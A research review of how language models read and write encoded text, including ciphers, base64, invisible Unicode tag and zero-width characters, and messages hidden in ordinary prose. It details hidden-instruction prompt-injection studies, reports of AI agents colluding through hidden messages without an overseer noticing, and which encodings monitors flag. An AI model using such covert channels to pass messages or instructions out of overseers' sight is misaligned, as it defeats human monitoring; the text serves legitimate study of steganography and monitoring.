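The researchers counted these variants in a large collection of web text and found between 8 and 68 examples of each. GPT-4's writing accuracy rose from 23% to 42% as the variants became more common. Its reading accuracy did not vary significantly, and neither did GPT-3.5's. They suggest that removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one.

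A model is less sure of the rule for a rare variant, but a reader can make up for this with knowledge of English, which serves as the prior in Bayes' rule. Reading Pig Latin requires this knowledge, because "ethay" could stand for "the" or "het" and the encoding rule doesn't settle which. GPT-4 read 83% of likely sentences in Pig Latin correctly but only 28% of unlikely ones.

Rarity still hurts reading when the encoding changes the text enough. The researchers invented a version of Pig Latin that adds "-uv" to every word instead of "-ay". With this version, GPT-4's writing accuracy fell from 39% to 13%, and its reading also became significantly worse. Shifting each letter by 2 hurts reading far more because it changes every letter, while Pig Latin leaves most of a word visible for a reader who doesn't know the exact rule.

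#### A pull toward familiar ciphers

Gross, Kaya and colleagues, in *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, found that a model can write in a common cipher when pushed toward a rare one. They compared a small Llama model's internal activity on English text and on similar text encoded with a shift of 7. They then added the difference to the model's internal state as it answered prompts, which should have pushed it to write with a shift of 7. On cipher tasks, the model wrote mostly in rot-13 instead, and it did the same when they tried a shift of 21.

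Writing can also fail in a way that doesn't involve English. A model may produce well-formed text in the wrong cipher because it has seen that cipher more often.

### Tokens and spelling

A common English word is often a single token, while its enciphered form usually breaks into several. A model reading enciphered text receives all these fragments at once and can answer in whole words, but a model writing it has to output the fragments one by one and can make a mistake on each. Even rot-13, which keeps the number of characters the same, can make the answer longer in tokens.

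Could this explain GPT-4's rot-13 scores without output probability? If the model had the same accuracy per token in both directions, and its mistakes were independent, its 51% at reading would become 21% at writing if the enciphered sentences took 2.3 times as many tokens. That is plausible. But the altered sentences had replacement words of matching length, so their ratio should be similar. GPT-4 read 13% of the shuffled sentences correctly, and the same calculation predicts that it would write about 1%:

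0.13^2.3 ≈ 0.01

It actually wrote 11%. The number of tokens may contribute to the gap, but it can't be the main cause, because the gap would then persist on unlikely sentences.

GPT-4 could also spell its tokens. When the researchers asked it to spell 1,000 single-token words, it got 99.9% right. Its enciphering mistakes seem to arise when it has to use those spellings inside longer words. Asked to encipher "governance has been frustrating daily", it wrote something that decodes to "govance has been frustring dayly".

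A model reading that text could easily correct "govance" to "governance", but a model writing it can't catch the error this way, because "tbinapr" looks no stranger than the correct "tbireanapr".

Maveli and colleagues argue that tokens are not the main obstacle in their compression tasks. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B are the same size and divide text into the same tokens, but QwQ averaged 15.7 on arithmetic coding while Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 8.5. This shows that training matters a great deal, but not whether tokens make writing harder than reading, because the comparison is between two models rather than between reading and writing.

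### Mistakes that affect later output

Under exact-match scoring, one wrong character makes the whole answer wrong. A model that makes a mistake while writing has to continue from it, but any further mistakes this causes can't lower the score, so they can't explain why a model scores lower at writing than at reading.

Early mistakes affect how wrong an answer becomes, and they do more damage in reading than in writing. Given a sentence encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Once the model had written "Wait", a different English sentence became the more likely continuation.

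When a model makes a mistake in writing encoded text, the wrong fragment has no familiar continuation that could lead the model away from the right answer. This fits Musawi and Lu's finding that GPT-4o's incorrect encodings were still mostly right, while most of the text in its incorrect decodings was wrong. *Embers of Autoregression* also reports small writing mistakes, with a cipher that replaces each letter with the one to its right on a keyboard. Even with every replacement listed in the prompt, GPT-4 encoded only 12% of sentences correctly, but its typical answer was four edits away from the right one.

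In the study, two kinds of step-by-step prompt substantially improved decoding of shift ciphers but seemed to make encoding worse. The study doesn't establish why. One possibility is that, when encoding, the model still has to join the letters into an unfamiliar string at the end, after a much longer answer in which it could make mistakes.

### Inside the models

A language model passes its input through a series of layers before it outputs each token. Gross and colleagues used the logit lens, a rough method that shows which token a model would output if it stopped at a given layer. They applied it to three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, using common single-token words.

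When the models read an enciphered word, the whole English word appeared as one token, without any sign of letter-by-letter decoding. When they wrote one, they usually started from the English word, split it into pieces and changed the letters only at the end. For example, Llama 3.1 8B wrote "water" in Leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits. The English word appeared around layers 22 to 24, began to split at layer 28 and changed to "w4t3r" in the last two layers. Qwen 3 8B followed the same pattern, with the English word at layer 32 and the enciphered letters at layers 35 and 36.

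This suggests a mechanical reason for the gap. A model reading encoded text can output a word as soon as it has recognized it, while a model writing encoded text has to recover the word, split it into pieces and convert them, with few layers left for the conversion. It then has to repeat much of this work for the next piece.

The evidence is limited because Gross and colleagues looked only at prompts that the models answered correctly. Llama wrote nothing correctly in seven of the ten ciphers, including rot-13 and base64, so its results come from ciphers that keep most or all of a word's letters. The difficulty also seems to disappear for single words in larger models. GPT-5 wrote 299 of 300 answers correctly without a reasoning step.

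Other studies find signs of plaintext inside models. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) rewrote tasks with substitution ciphers and found that six models did slightly but consistently better when the substitution was reversible. It also reports evidence that models decode the text internally. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) found English words in the middle layers of a model trained to write its reasoning in rot-13. *À la recherche du sens perdu* (2025) proposes, as speculation, that models strip out irrelevant characters, guess the shift and match the result to a familiar concept.

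#### Base64

Base64 may work differently. When Gemma 2 9B wrote a word in base64, the English word never appeared in the layers, and the model produced the first two characters of the answer directly. This looks more like recall than conversion. Gemma got 16 of its 30 base64 answers right but none in rot-13, even though rot-13 has a simpler rule.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) broke the internal activity of a much simpler model, with only one layer, into thousands of features, which are patterns that respond to particular kinds of text. Three features responded to base64. One preferred letters and another preferred single digits. This is because two digits in a row normally form one token, so the token after a single digit is unlikely to begin with a digit.

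The remaining feature responded to base64 that decodes to readable text, such as "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces. Even this tiny model had learned to tell encoded text from other base64. But all three features help predict what base64 usually looks like, and a string can look right without encoding the right message. A model that relies on such patterns could encode a common phrase correctly and still get a password wrong.

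## Does the gap hold for invisible characters and bit-level encodings?

No published study appears to have scored models on both reading and writing these encodings with the same texts, so it is unknown whether the gap holds for them. Several studies have tested reading, with very mixed results. The evidence on writing consists of two informal demonstrations, a study of memorized invisible characters, and a proof that models can produce broken characters when building them from bytes.

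### How the encodings work

Unicode gives each character a number called a code point, which programmers usually write in hexadecimal. The letter R is U+0052. Most software stores these numbers in UTF-8, which uses one byte for each basic English letter, digit or punctuation mark and two to four bytes for everything else.

The code point of an invisible tag character is the ordinary character's code point plus E0000, so R becomes U+E0052, which takes four bytes to store.

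Tags are one case of a more general method, which K. O. T. Erziev tested in *À la recherche du sens perdu*. In a character that takes several bytes, some bits only mark which byte starts the character and which bytes continue it, and the rest make up its code point. Erziev put the eight bits of an ordinary letter into the last eight bits of the code point and kept the earlier bits the same throughout the message. Each choice of earlier bits gives a different encoding, and 4,342 of these encodings are valid. The table shows R as an ordinary letter and in three of them.

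| Form of "R" | Code point | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letter | U+0052 | 52 |
| Japanese character げ | U+3052 | E3 81 92 |
| Byzantine musical symbol | U+1D052 | F0 9D 81 92 |
| Tag character (invisible) | U+E0052 | F3 A0 81 92 |

All three encodings of R end in the bytes 81 92. The bytes before them stay the same for every letter of the message, so a model that has learned to read one of these encodings may be able to read others.

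Zero-width binary turns the eight bits of R, 01010010, into eight invisible characters, each three bytes long. *Sneaky Bits*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes the same method with a different pair of characters. It also describes a more compact method based on variation selectors, invisible characters that normally adjust the appearance of the character before them. Unicode has 256 of these, so each possible byte can have its own.

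Bacon's cipher is visible but also uses only two symbols. Researchers have tested models on the version that numbers the letters from 0 to 25 and writes each number as five binary digits, with A for 0 and B for 1. H is number 7, or 00111, so it becomes AABBB. "Hi" becomes AABBBABAAA.

Graves's hidden messages include "Reply VIOLET", which has 12 characters. Its length varies greatly between encodings:

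| Encoding | Characters | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 12 | 12 |
| Tag characters | 12 | 48 |
| Bacon's cipher, without the space | 55 | 55 |
| Zero-width binary | 96 | 288 |

If a model leaves out one tag character, the message loses one letter, but a missing binary digit shifts every digit after it. For example, if a model writes "Hi!" in binary and drops the last digit of the H, a program that reads the digits in groups of eight gets 11010010, which is not an ASCII letter, instead of the "i".

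### Following hidden instructions

Graves used 30 trivia questions, each with an invisible message telling the model to give a different answer. The model counted as following the message only if it gave the hidden answer and left out the visible question's answer. Some prompts said nothing about hidden text, some named the code points involved, and others explained the whole decoding rule. The study graded 8,308 outputs from five models, with and without a tool for running Python code. These are the shares of hidden messages that each model followed, averaged over all the prompts:

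| Model | Without tools | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Without tools or hints, no model followed more than 1.1% of the messages. With the tool but no hint, the models followed only 0% to 11%. With both the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every message written in tags. As with base64, a short program does the decoding, so the results with Python are weak evidence of whether a model could read the text itself.

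The best encoding depended on the model. Across all tool settings combined, Claude Opus 4 followed 43.3% of messages in tags and 18.2% in zero-width binary. Claude Sonnet 4 also did better with tags, but Claude Haiku 4.5, another Anthropic model, did slightly better with binary. GPT-5.2 followed 20.6% of messages in binary and almost none in tags.

#### Reading without obeying

A model has to read at least part of the message to give the hidden answer, but it can also read the message and ignore it, so these scores are a minimum for how well the models read. For example, when Graves replaced the plain instruction with a more forceful one, the share that Claude Opus 4 followed fell from 32.0% to 23.9%. The forceful messages should have been easier to decode, because they always came with the full decoding rule and many of the plain ones did not. Claude Opus 4 probably read some of the forceful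 messages and chose the visible question's answer anyway.

Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, got very different results with tags. They designed a tool for teachers that hides an instruction in an assignment. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot, the instruction tells the chatbot to add a reminder about honest work and a fixed phrase at the end. The prompts didn't hint at hidden text, but the Claude models they tested, up to Claude 4, added the phrase in every trial, as did Gemini, Grok and the large open model Qwen3-235B.

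The Claude 4 generation includes two of the models that almost never followed hidden messages without hints in Graves's test. One likely reason the two studies' results differ is that following the teachers' instruction adds something to the answer, while following Graves's message makes the answer wrong. The studies also accessed the models in different ways. The teachers' study ran only 12 trials per model, and its ratings draw partly on other people's reports. Still, near-zero scores in Graves's test are weak evidence that a model cannot read tags.

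Claude Opus 5 gave the clearest example of reading without obeying. It told the user that the assignment contained hidden instructions, summarized them, and said it had not acted on them. Graves's scoring would have counted this as a failure to follow the message, even though the model read it.

#### Text that may never reach the model

GPT-5.2 may have scored near zero on tags in Graves's test because OpenAI removed the tag characters before the model saw them, in which case the score doesn't show how well it can read tags. Aiersilan and colleagues infer that OpenAI does this in the latest GPT-5 chat products, which never added the phrase in their tests. But Graves used OpenAI's programming interface, which may treat hidden characters differently.

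Graves suggests instead that OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may merge tag characters. But *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) lists every OpenAI model since GPT-2 as having a byte-level tokenizer, which can represent any character as a series of bytes. The tags should therefore not disappear at this step, although the model may still read the resulting tokens poorly.

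Meta's Llama 3 also never added the phrase. Aiersilan and colleagues write that the tags do not survive its tokenizer, but the same objection applies, because Llama 3's tokenizer is also byte-level. The model could equally have received the tags and been unable to read them.

### Thousands of unfamiliar encodings

Erziev wrote one short message, "say abracadabra", in thousands of encodings and gave each encoded version to models both by itself and with the word "decipher" in front. An answer counted as correct if it contained a word within three character edits of "abracadabra". Because of costs and usage limits, Erziev tested some models on only part of the set.

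| Model | Encodings tested | Read without a prompt | Read with "decipher" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,342 | 301 (6.9%) | 1,299 (29.9%) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4,342 | 90 (2.1%) | 449 (10.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 4,342 | 177 (4.1%) | 277 (6.4%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 4,342 | 93 (2.1%) | 144 (3.3%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,445 | 9 (0.6%) | 29 (2.0%) |
| o1-mini | 990 | 5 (0.5%) | 16 (1.6%) |
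| Qwen2.5 32B | 4,342 | 24 (0.6%) | 41 (0.9%) |
| GPT-4o | 1,416 | 14 (1.0%) | 13 (0.9%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 4,342 | 3 (0.1%) | 15 (0.3%) |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the message in almost a third of the encodings with its reasoning mode off. Few of these encodings could have been common in its training text, so it must have applied a general pattern. Adding the word "decipher" more than quadrupled its score, which again suggests that models can read hidden text they would otherwise ignore. Different models tended to read different encodings, even within the Claude family.

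The choice of message may have made the test easier. "Abracadabra" is a famous word with an unusual pattern of five a's and "abra" at both ends. A model could recognize the repeated characters and guess the word without decoding each letter. A one-message test can't show how often this happened, or how the models would do on a random password.

In a smaller test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Erziev put the letter's bits at the start of the code point instead of the end, and the model understood under 1% of the encodings. The usual arrangement turns neighboring letters into neighboring Unicode characters, while this one puts them far apart, often in unrelated parts of Unicode.

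The one success may come from memory. That encoding turns R (U+0052) into U+5200, the Chinese character for "knife". The same substitution happens when a program reads text in UTF-16, another Unicode format, with the two bytes in each pair swapped. This is an old and common software fault, so Claude may have seen examples of it on the web.

### Bacon's cipher and token inflation

Models from 2024 could not read Bacon's cipher, even though its rule is simple. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Mismatched-Generalization*, enciphered 501 texts in nine ways and asked each model to identify the method and recover the plaintext. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 98% of the Caesar texts and 96% of the Morse code texts exactly right, and GPT-4o got 81% of the Morse code texts right, but neither model got any of the Bacon texts right. Adding one solved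 example of each cipher to the prompt raised Claude's score on Bacon's cipher only to 1%.

The failed answers weren't close to the plaintext, either. Claude's answers for Bacon's cipher had an average similarity of 0.20 to the plaintext, compared with 0.21 for AES, a modern encryption method that nobody can read without the key. The Bacon texts leave out the spaces between words, which could have prevented some exact matches, but an answer with every letter right and no spaces would still have scored far above 0.20.

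Maskey and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. Bacon's cipher is rare in training text, and it causes severe token inflation, meaning that the enciphered text takes many more tokens than the original:

| Form of the text | Average tokens | Compared with plaintext |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | 96 | 1.0 times |
| Caesar cipher | 238 | 2.5 times |
| Morse code | 661 | 6.9 times |
| Bacon's cipher | 760 | 7.9 times |

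Token inflation can't be the main cause, because Morse code takes nearly as many tokens and Claude read it almost perfectly. Familiarity is a better explanation, since Morse code is common on the web. The prompt did not name the cipher, so the test does not show what the models would do if they knew the rule.

The limit of 1,536 tokens per answer, including any working, may also have hurt performance. To read Bacon's cipher step by step, a model would normally start by copying the text out in groups of five letters. For a text of average length, the copying alone would use about half the limit.

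Zero-width binary, like Bacon's cipher, uses two symbols in groups of a fixed length. But its groups stand for ordinary bytes, and training data contains far more examples of bytes written in binary than of Bacon's cipher. The results for Bacon's cipher are therefore weak evidence of how well a model could read zero-width binary if given the rule.

### What is known about writing

Erziev allows that a model might understand an encoding without being able to write in it, but did not test writing. Graves also needed models to answer only in ordinary English. Informal demonstrations show that models can write some invisible text. In 2024, Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* presented a customized version of ChatGPT that printed a user's text as tag characters. A separate program decoded the example correctly, but the post gives no error rate.

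Binary seems to be harder. The later post from Embrace The Red asked chatbots to write "Trust No AI - Johann was here" using two invisible characters. ChatGPT could do it when it could run code, but without tools, ChatGPT and Grok gave "somewhat mixed results". The phrase has 29 characters, so at eight bits each, a correct answer is an unbroken string of 232 invisible characters. Without code, the model has to keep its place in that string and get every bit right.

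#### Invisible text from memory

Models can learn to output exact sequences of invisible characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) aims to help writers find out whether a company has trained a model on their work. The researchers inserted invisible marks between the words of blog posts, poems and news articles, then fine-tuned two small open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on collections that included the marked texts.

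Each mark had two parts, the second of which was a sequence of 12 invisible characters drawn from a set of 121. The researchers gave a model a passage containing the first part and checked whether it continued with the second. Models trained on only a few marked documents rarely did. With enough marked documents, often several dozen, the success rate rose sharply and leveled off at between 75% and 98% of passages. In more than 100,000 checks with marks that were not in the training data, the models never produced the second part by chance.

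The models therefore had no basic difficulty outputting invisible characters, but they were repeating memorized sequences, which is a different skill from encoding a new message. The method also relied on groups of four invisible characters because single ones had worked poorly in early trials.

#### Broken characters

Writing characters byte by byte can fail in a way that reading does not. A rare character may have no token of its own, so the model has to build it from tokens that each hold only part of it. Firestone and colleagues prove that any model with such partial tokens can produce invalid UTF-8, because a partial token is invalid by itself and nothing in the vocabulary forces the model to output the missing bytes next to it. This applies to all the model families they examined, including GPT, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma.

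To write "R" as a tag, for example, a model has to produce the bytes F3 A0 81 92. If it leaves out 81, the remaining bytes do not form a character, and software usually replaces them with a replacement character, often shown as a question mark in a black diamond. Other mistakes produce a valid character with the wrong meaning. If the model writes 80 instead of 81 in the tags for "r" and "t", it gets the tags for "2" and "4".

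A model reading hidden text rarely faces this problem, because the characters in the prompt are normally valid and it can answer in ordinary one-byte letters. A model writing base64 rarely faces it either, because base64 uses only one-byte characters. Broken characters could therefore add to any read-write gap in invisible encodings, but not in base64. However, the proof shows only that such mistakes are possible, and they may be rare, since chatbots regularly write emoji without trouble and most emoji take four bytes.

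Software can also break characters that the model wrote correctly. Firestone and colleagues describe several programs that ran language models and converted each token to text as soon as it arrived. When a character was split between two tokens, the program treated each half as an error. A writing test that used such a program would count the program's mistakes as the model's.

### The missing experiment

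To measure the gap, researchers would have to ask a model to encode and decode the same texts, without a code tool and with the rule explained each time. They would also have to ask it to transcribe the encoded messages rather than obey them, because a model can read an instruction without following it. The texts should include random strings, because a model can guess a word like "abracadabra" from a few letters.

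The researchers would also need to check that the characters reach the model, which is easiest with an open model because they can inspect its input tokens. They would have to save the raw output tokens before any software converts them to text, so that they could count broken characters separately from valid but wrong ones.

Comparing tags with zero-width binary would show how much of the gap comes from length. If a model made independent mistakes in 1% of the characters it outputs, it would read a 12-character message perfectly 89% of the time in either encoding. It would also write the message perfectly 89% of the time in tags, but only 38% of the time in zero-width binary, which takes 96 characters. Length alone would therefore produce a gap of about 50 percentage points for binary and none for tags.

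A gap for tags would therefore need another explanation, such as broken characters or the model's preference for likely text. A version with visible 0s and 1s would help explain a gap for binary. If a model could write the visible digits correctly but not the invisible characters, the problem would be producing those characters, since the sequence of bits is the same.

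## When a message is hidden in ordinary prose, does the writer or the reader fail?

The writer causes most failures when a rule fixes where each letter of the message goes. When the message is in a pattern that nobody has described to the reader, such as word lengths, most models fail at reading because they can't find the symbols they need to decode.

Hiding a message in prose adds work for both the writer and the reader. A model writing base64 only has to output the right string, but a model hiding a message also has to answer a user's question in text that looks normal. The reader has to find the encoded symbols in that text before it can decode them.

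### What a joint score leaves open

Conventional steganography uses a pair of matched algorithms. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that embeds the message and one that extracts it, designed so that the second undoes the first. An engineer can test each separately. Two chatbots given a rule in plain words have no guarantee of matching, because either can misapply the rule or interpret it differently from the other.

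Researchers have mostly tested writer-reader pairs by end-to-end recovery, which checks only the final message. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, GPT-4 models coordinated through hidden messages in about 26% of attempts without an overseer noticing, but the score doesn't show why the other attempts failed.

Even a carefully designed joint score has this problem. Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, gave one copy of a model two words, such as "vessel" and "hotel", and asked it to describe both so that another copy could tell which was the target. They ran each pair twice, with a different target each time, and counted a success only if the reader was right both times. A reader that always picks "hotel" scores zero, while random guessing scores 25%.

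When the writer had to avoid obvious signals, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 8.7%, far below chance. This could happen if the reader strongly preferred certain words, or if the writer ran out of tokens before finishing its descriptions, which also counted as a failure.

### Scoring each role separately

Tailor and colleagues scored the writer and the reader separately on the same texts. They used three fast, inexpensive models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received an ordinary user request, a private message of one to four words, and an encoding rule, and had to hide the message in its answer. Another copy of the same model then received the request, the answer and the rule, and tried to recover the message. All three models could reason before answering, although GPT ran on a low reasoning setting.

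Three of the six rules were base64, hexadecimal and 8-bit binary, and a fourth replaced each letter with another from a fixed list. The other two spelled out the message with the first letters of every sentence or every other sentence. There were 400 texts for each combination of model and rule, or 7,200 in total.

A separate program, which knew the private message, checked whether it could reconstruct that message from each text. Combining this check with the reader's answer gives four possible outcomes:

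| | Reader recovered the message | Reader did not |
|---|---|---|
| Program found the message | Both roles apparently worked: 3,861 | The reader missed it: 168 |
| Program did not find it | Unexplained success: 946 | Cause unclear: 2,201 |

The table leaves out 14 recoveries from texts that stated the message openly and 10 texts for which the reader gave no usable result.

The program's positive results are much stronger evidence than its negative ones. When the researchers tested some of its checks on 1,500 texts paired with the wrong message, it never reported a match. But it can only check for patterns that someone has programmed, so it may miss a message that is there.

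### Letters at the start of sentences

The two sentence rules show the writer's performance most clearly because they specify where every letter must go. For each model, the table shows how many of the 400 texts had every letter in place and how many of those the model could then read.

| Model | Rule | Written correctly | Of these, read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Every sentence | 374 | 370 |
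| Claude | Every sentence | 221 | 208 |
| GPT | Every sentence | 210 | 201 |
| Gemini | Every other sentence | 338 | 324 |
| Claude | Every other sentence | 262 | 243 |
| GPT | Every other sentence | 17 | 17 |

Overall, the models wrote 59% of the texts correctly and read 96% of the correct ones. These figures cover different sets of texts, so the 37-percentage-point difference isn't a clean measure of the read-write gap. Short messages are easier to write, so they probably make up a larger share of the correctly written texts than of all the texts. The tasks also aren't exact inverses, because only the writer has to compose an answer to the user's request.

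GPT failed under the alternating rule mostly because its texts were too short. A 12-letter message needs at least 23 sentences, and 337 of GPT's 400 texts had too few sentences for their message. Another 46 were long enough but had wrong letters. GPT read all 17 correct texts successfully, so the failures here were clearly in the writing.

Counting only perfect texts understates how well the writers did. Under the simpler rule, GPT got every letter right in only about half of its texts, but it got 78% of the letters right on average. A reader can often guess a short English phrase from most of its letters. Across both rules, the readers recovered 294 messages from texts with missing or misplaced letters. Gemini recovered 56 of the 62 messages it had encoded incorrectly under the alternating rule.

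### Patterns that nobody specified

The binary rule required the models to turn each character into eight bits but didn't specify how to put those bits into prose. Gemini never wrote out a message as a string of 0s and 1s, so the program's original checks found nothing in any of its 400 binary texts. Gemini still recovered 331 of the messages.

The researchers found that many of the texts used the words themselves as symbols. In 158 texts, odd and even word lengths stood for the two bit values. One of Gemini's answers, which began "That old union was soon made the first", took 96 words to spell "serene lakes" this way.

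The match can't be a coincidence. If odd and even lengths were equally common, 96 words would fit a given message by chance in about one of every 2^96 (8 × 10^28) texts. But the researchers don't claim that the model chose the pattern deliberately, and they call these findings exploratory because they designed the checks after seeing the texts.

They added checks for six such patterns. Another common pattern used the first letter of each word, with A to M for one bit and N to Z for the other. The new checks found messages in 706 more texts, 675 of them by Gemini, 23 by Claude and 8 by GPT. This moved Gemini ahead of GPT. The share of texts in which the program found the message rose from 42.8% to 71.0% for Gemini, and from 49.4% to 49.8% for GPT.

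A text can carry a recoverable message and still look suspicious. A monitoring model that knew neither the message nor the rule rated Gemini's word-length texts as more suspicious than ordinary Gemini answers in about 98% of comparisons, and Gemini's first-letter texts as more suspicious in 72%, counting ties as half.

### Finding the symbols

To compare readers, the researchers gave all three models the same texts. In the 158 texts that hid messages using word lengths, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT 19 and Claude 1. In the 162 texts that used the two halves of the alphabet, Gemini recovered 158, and GPT and Claude recovered one each. A general inability to decode doesn't explain GPT's and Claude's failures, because all three models could read nearly all of the base64 and hexadecimal strings written out in other texts.

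Gemini had an advantage because it had written nearly all the word-length texts. The instructions mentioned only binary, so a reader had to work out that the word lengths mattered. A copy of the writer may be more likely to think of the same pattern. Shirnin and Kudelya likewise found that models coordinated better with copies of themselves than with other models.

When the text followed a rule that both the writer and the reader knew, it mattered much less who had written it. GPT recovered 43 of the 45 messages Claude wrote this way, and Claude recovered 41. GPT recovered all 27 of its own messages, and Claude recovered 26 of them.

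#### Extraction and reconstruction

Reading these texts takes two steps. The reader first has to extract the symbols, such as a string of bits, and then rebuild the message from them. Tailor and colleagues separated these steps with 72 of Gemini's texts, 12 for each of the six added patterns. These are the numbers of messages that Claude and GPT recovered:

| What the reader received | Claude | GPT |
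|---|---|---|
| The text and the original rule | 5 | 16 |
| The text and instructions for extracting the symbols | 57 | 30 |
| Symbols that the same model had extracted | 25 | 29 |
| The correct symbols | 56 | 72 |

The first two rows ignore spaces and punctuation, while the last two require an exact match.

GPT rebuilt every message when it was given the correct symbols, but only 29 when it had to extract the symbols itself, even though the researchers had explained the pattern and marked the relevant part of the text. GPT's failures therefore came from extraction. Extraction was also Claude's main problem, but Claude failed to rebuild 16 messages even from the correct symbols.

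Word lengths were especially hard. Even with the instructions, neither model extracted a fully correct string of bits from any of the 12 word-length texts. When given the correct bits, GPT rebuilt all 12 messages and Claude rebuilt 11.

But a reader doesn't always need perfect symbols. When Claude had the instructions and could go straight from the text to the message, it got 6 of the 12 word-length messages exactly right. It may have repaired wrong bits by looking for a plausible phrase, though the test doesn't show how it reached its answers.

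GPT had the opposite problem. In 29 texts, it could separately extract the symbols correctly and rebuild the message from the correct symbols. When it had to do both steps in one answer, it failed on 15 of the 29.

The experiment can't show how often models would fail in general, because the researchers chose equal numbers of texts for each pattern and used the private message to locate the relevant words. But it does show that a text can contain a message that a particular reader can't use. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by defining usable information in terms of what the reader can decode.

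#### Counting letters across a long text

Extracting bits from word lengths is hard partly because models miscount letters. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to count the characters in English words. Without reasoning, the models were right for 97.7% of single-token words but only 46.2% of words with six or more tokens. Larni and colleagues attribute the errors to the way tokens hide letters. But words with more tokens are usually longer, and Uzan and Pinter found that a word's length mattered more for counting.

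Gemini's word-length example mostly uses short, common words, which should be the easy cases. The difficulty is that there are so many of them. If a model classified each word correctly 97.7% of the time, independently, it would get all 96 words right only about 11% of the time:

0.977^96 ≈ 0.11

With reasoning, the models in *SyntaxBench* counted the single-token words perfectly, so a model that reasons may have more trouble keeping its place than counting. Another of the benchmark's tasks supports this. Models had to copy the characters between two numbered positions in a text of 200 to 500 words, and the best model was exactly right only 6.75% of the time when given four solved examples.

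### Right answers without exact reading

A reader can also return the right message without having read every symbol. Tailor and colleagues tested this by editing texts that Gemini had read correctly and checking that each edited text encoded the intended message. Gemini returned the new message in 48 of 49 cases when they replaced the whole message, and the original message in 59 of 60 cases when they only reworded the text. Gemini was therefore getting the message from the text rather than guessing it from the topic.

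Gemini did much worse when they changed a single letter of the message. In 58 such texts, it returned the old message 44 times, the new one 4 times, and something else 10 times. For example, when they changed "media molds us" to "meeia molds us", it still answered "media molds us". A test that compared the answer with the original message would have counted all 44 as successes.

Many of the changes created misspellings, so Gemini may have corrected them as a person would. This fits how models tend to replace unlikely text with more likely text when they decode ciphers. But Gemini didn't correct every oddity. It returned "mbrs beckons" unchanged, and it turned "pcean trash", a misspelling of "ocean trash", into "pecan trash". It also followed a change from "virtual care here" to "virtual case here", where both versions use real words.

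The edits don't show whether Gemini extracted the changed letter and then corrected it, or never extracted it properly. To tell which, researchers would need many edits that turn one ordinary phrase into another. If Gemini still returned the old phrase, spelling correction couldn't be the reason.

Like the edits, Shirnin and Kudelya's swapped targets test whether the answer changes when the hidden information does. But a swap between two words is a large change, so it can't show whether a reader notices small ones.

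### Which failures have a known cause?

The readers failed to recover 2,369 messages in the main experiment. The program found the message in 168 of these texts, or 7%, so the reader was at fault in those cases. The program's original checks found 110 of them, and the checks for the six added patterns found the other 58.

The rest aren't necessarily the writer's fault, because the program doesn't find every message. In the texts where it found nothing, the readers still recovered 946 messages, or 30%. About 290 of these came from the two sentence rules, where a reader could fill in missing or wrong letters. Many of the others may use patterns that the program doesn't check for. The readers are unlikely to have guessed many of the messages, because the researchers picked them independently of the user requests.

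The writer's part in the failures is clearer under the sentence rules. In 683 failures under these rules, or 29% of the total, the writer broke the rule by not putting all the letters in place, although a better reader might still have recovered some of the messages.

That leaves about 1,500 failures, or 64%, with no known cause. Almost half of them come from Claude and GPT under the binary rule. Either the writer never put the message in the text, or it used a pattern that neither the reader nor the program recognized. If researchers added checks for more patterns, some of these failures would turn out to be the reader's, as the 58 did. The same uncertainty affects tests of defenses, because a drop in recovery doesn't show whether the message is gone or only harder to read.

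### Six models and eight rules

Tailor and colleagues also ran a larger test of 19,200 texts, which added three small open models and two rules. One rule encoded four bits in four choices between similar words, such as "likely" for 0 and "probably" for 1. The other placed keywords after particular parts of speech. In this test, the program decoded each text by the assigned rule and compared the result with the private message. The main experiment used a different check, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

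This check also shows whether a reader returned what the writer had actually encoded. Under the alternating-sentence rule, GPT produced 382 texts whose letters did not spell the private message. The reader returned the private message in 19 of these, but in 287 it returned exactly what the letters did spell, so in those cases it read correctly and the writer had encoded the wrong message.

Gemini showed the opposite pattern under the keyword rule. In 140 texts, decoding the keywords with the rule did not give the private message. Gemini still recovered the private message from 132 of them and never gave the answer that the rule produced. The information must have reached the reader in a way the check didn't capture, but the study doesn't establish how.

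Most of the small Llama models' apparent successes came from texts that stated the message openly. Llama 3.1 8B recovered 9.3% of its messages, but about three-quarters of those came from such texts. It also reversed the usual gap between reading and writing. Under the rule that used every sentence, it wrote 82 texts that spelled the message correctly without stating it, but it could not recover the message from any of them.

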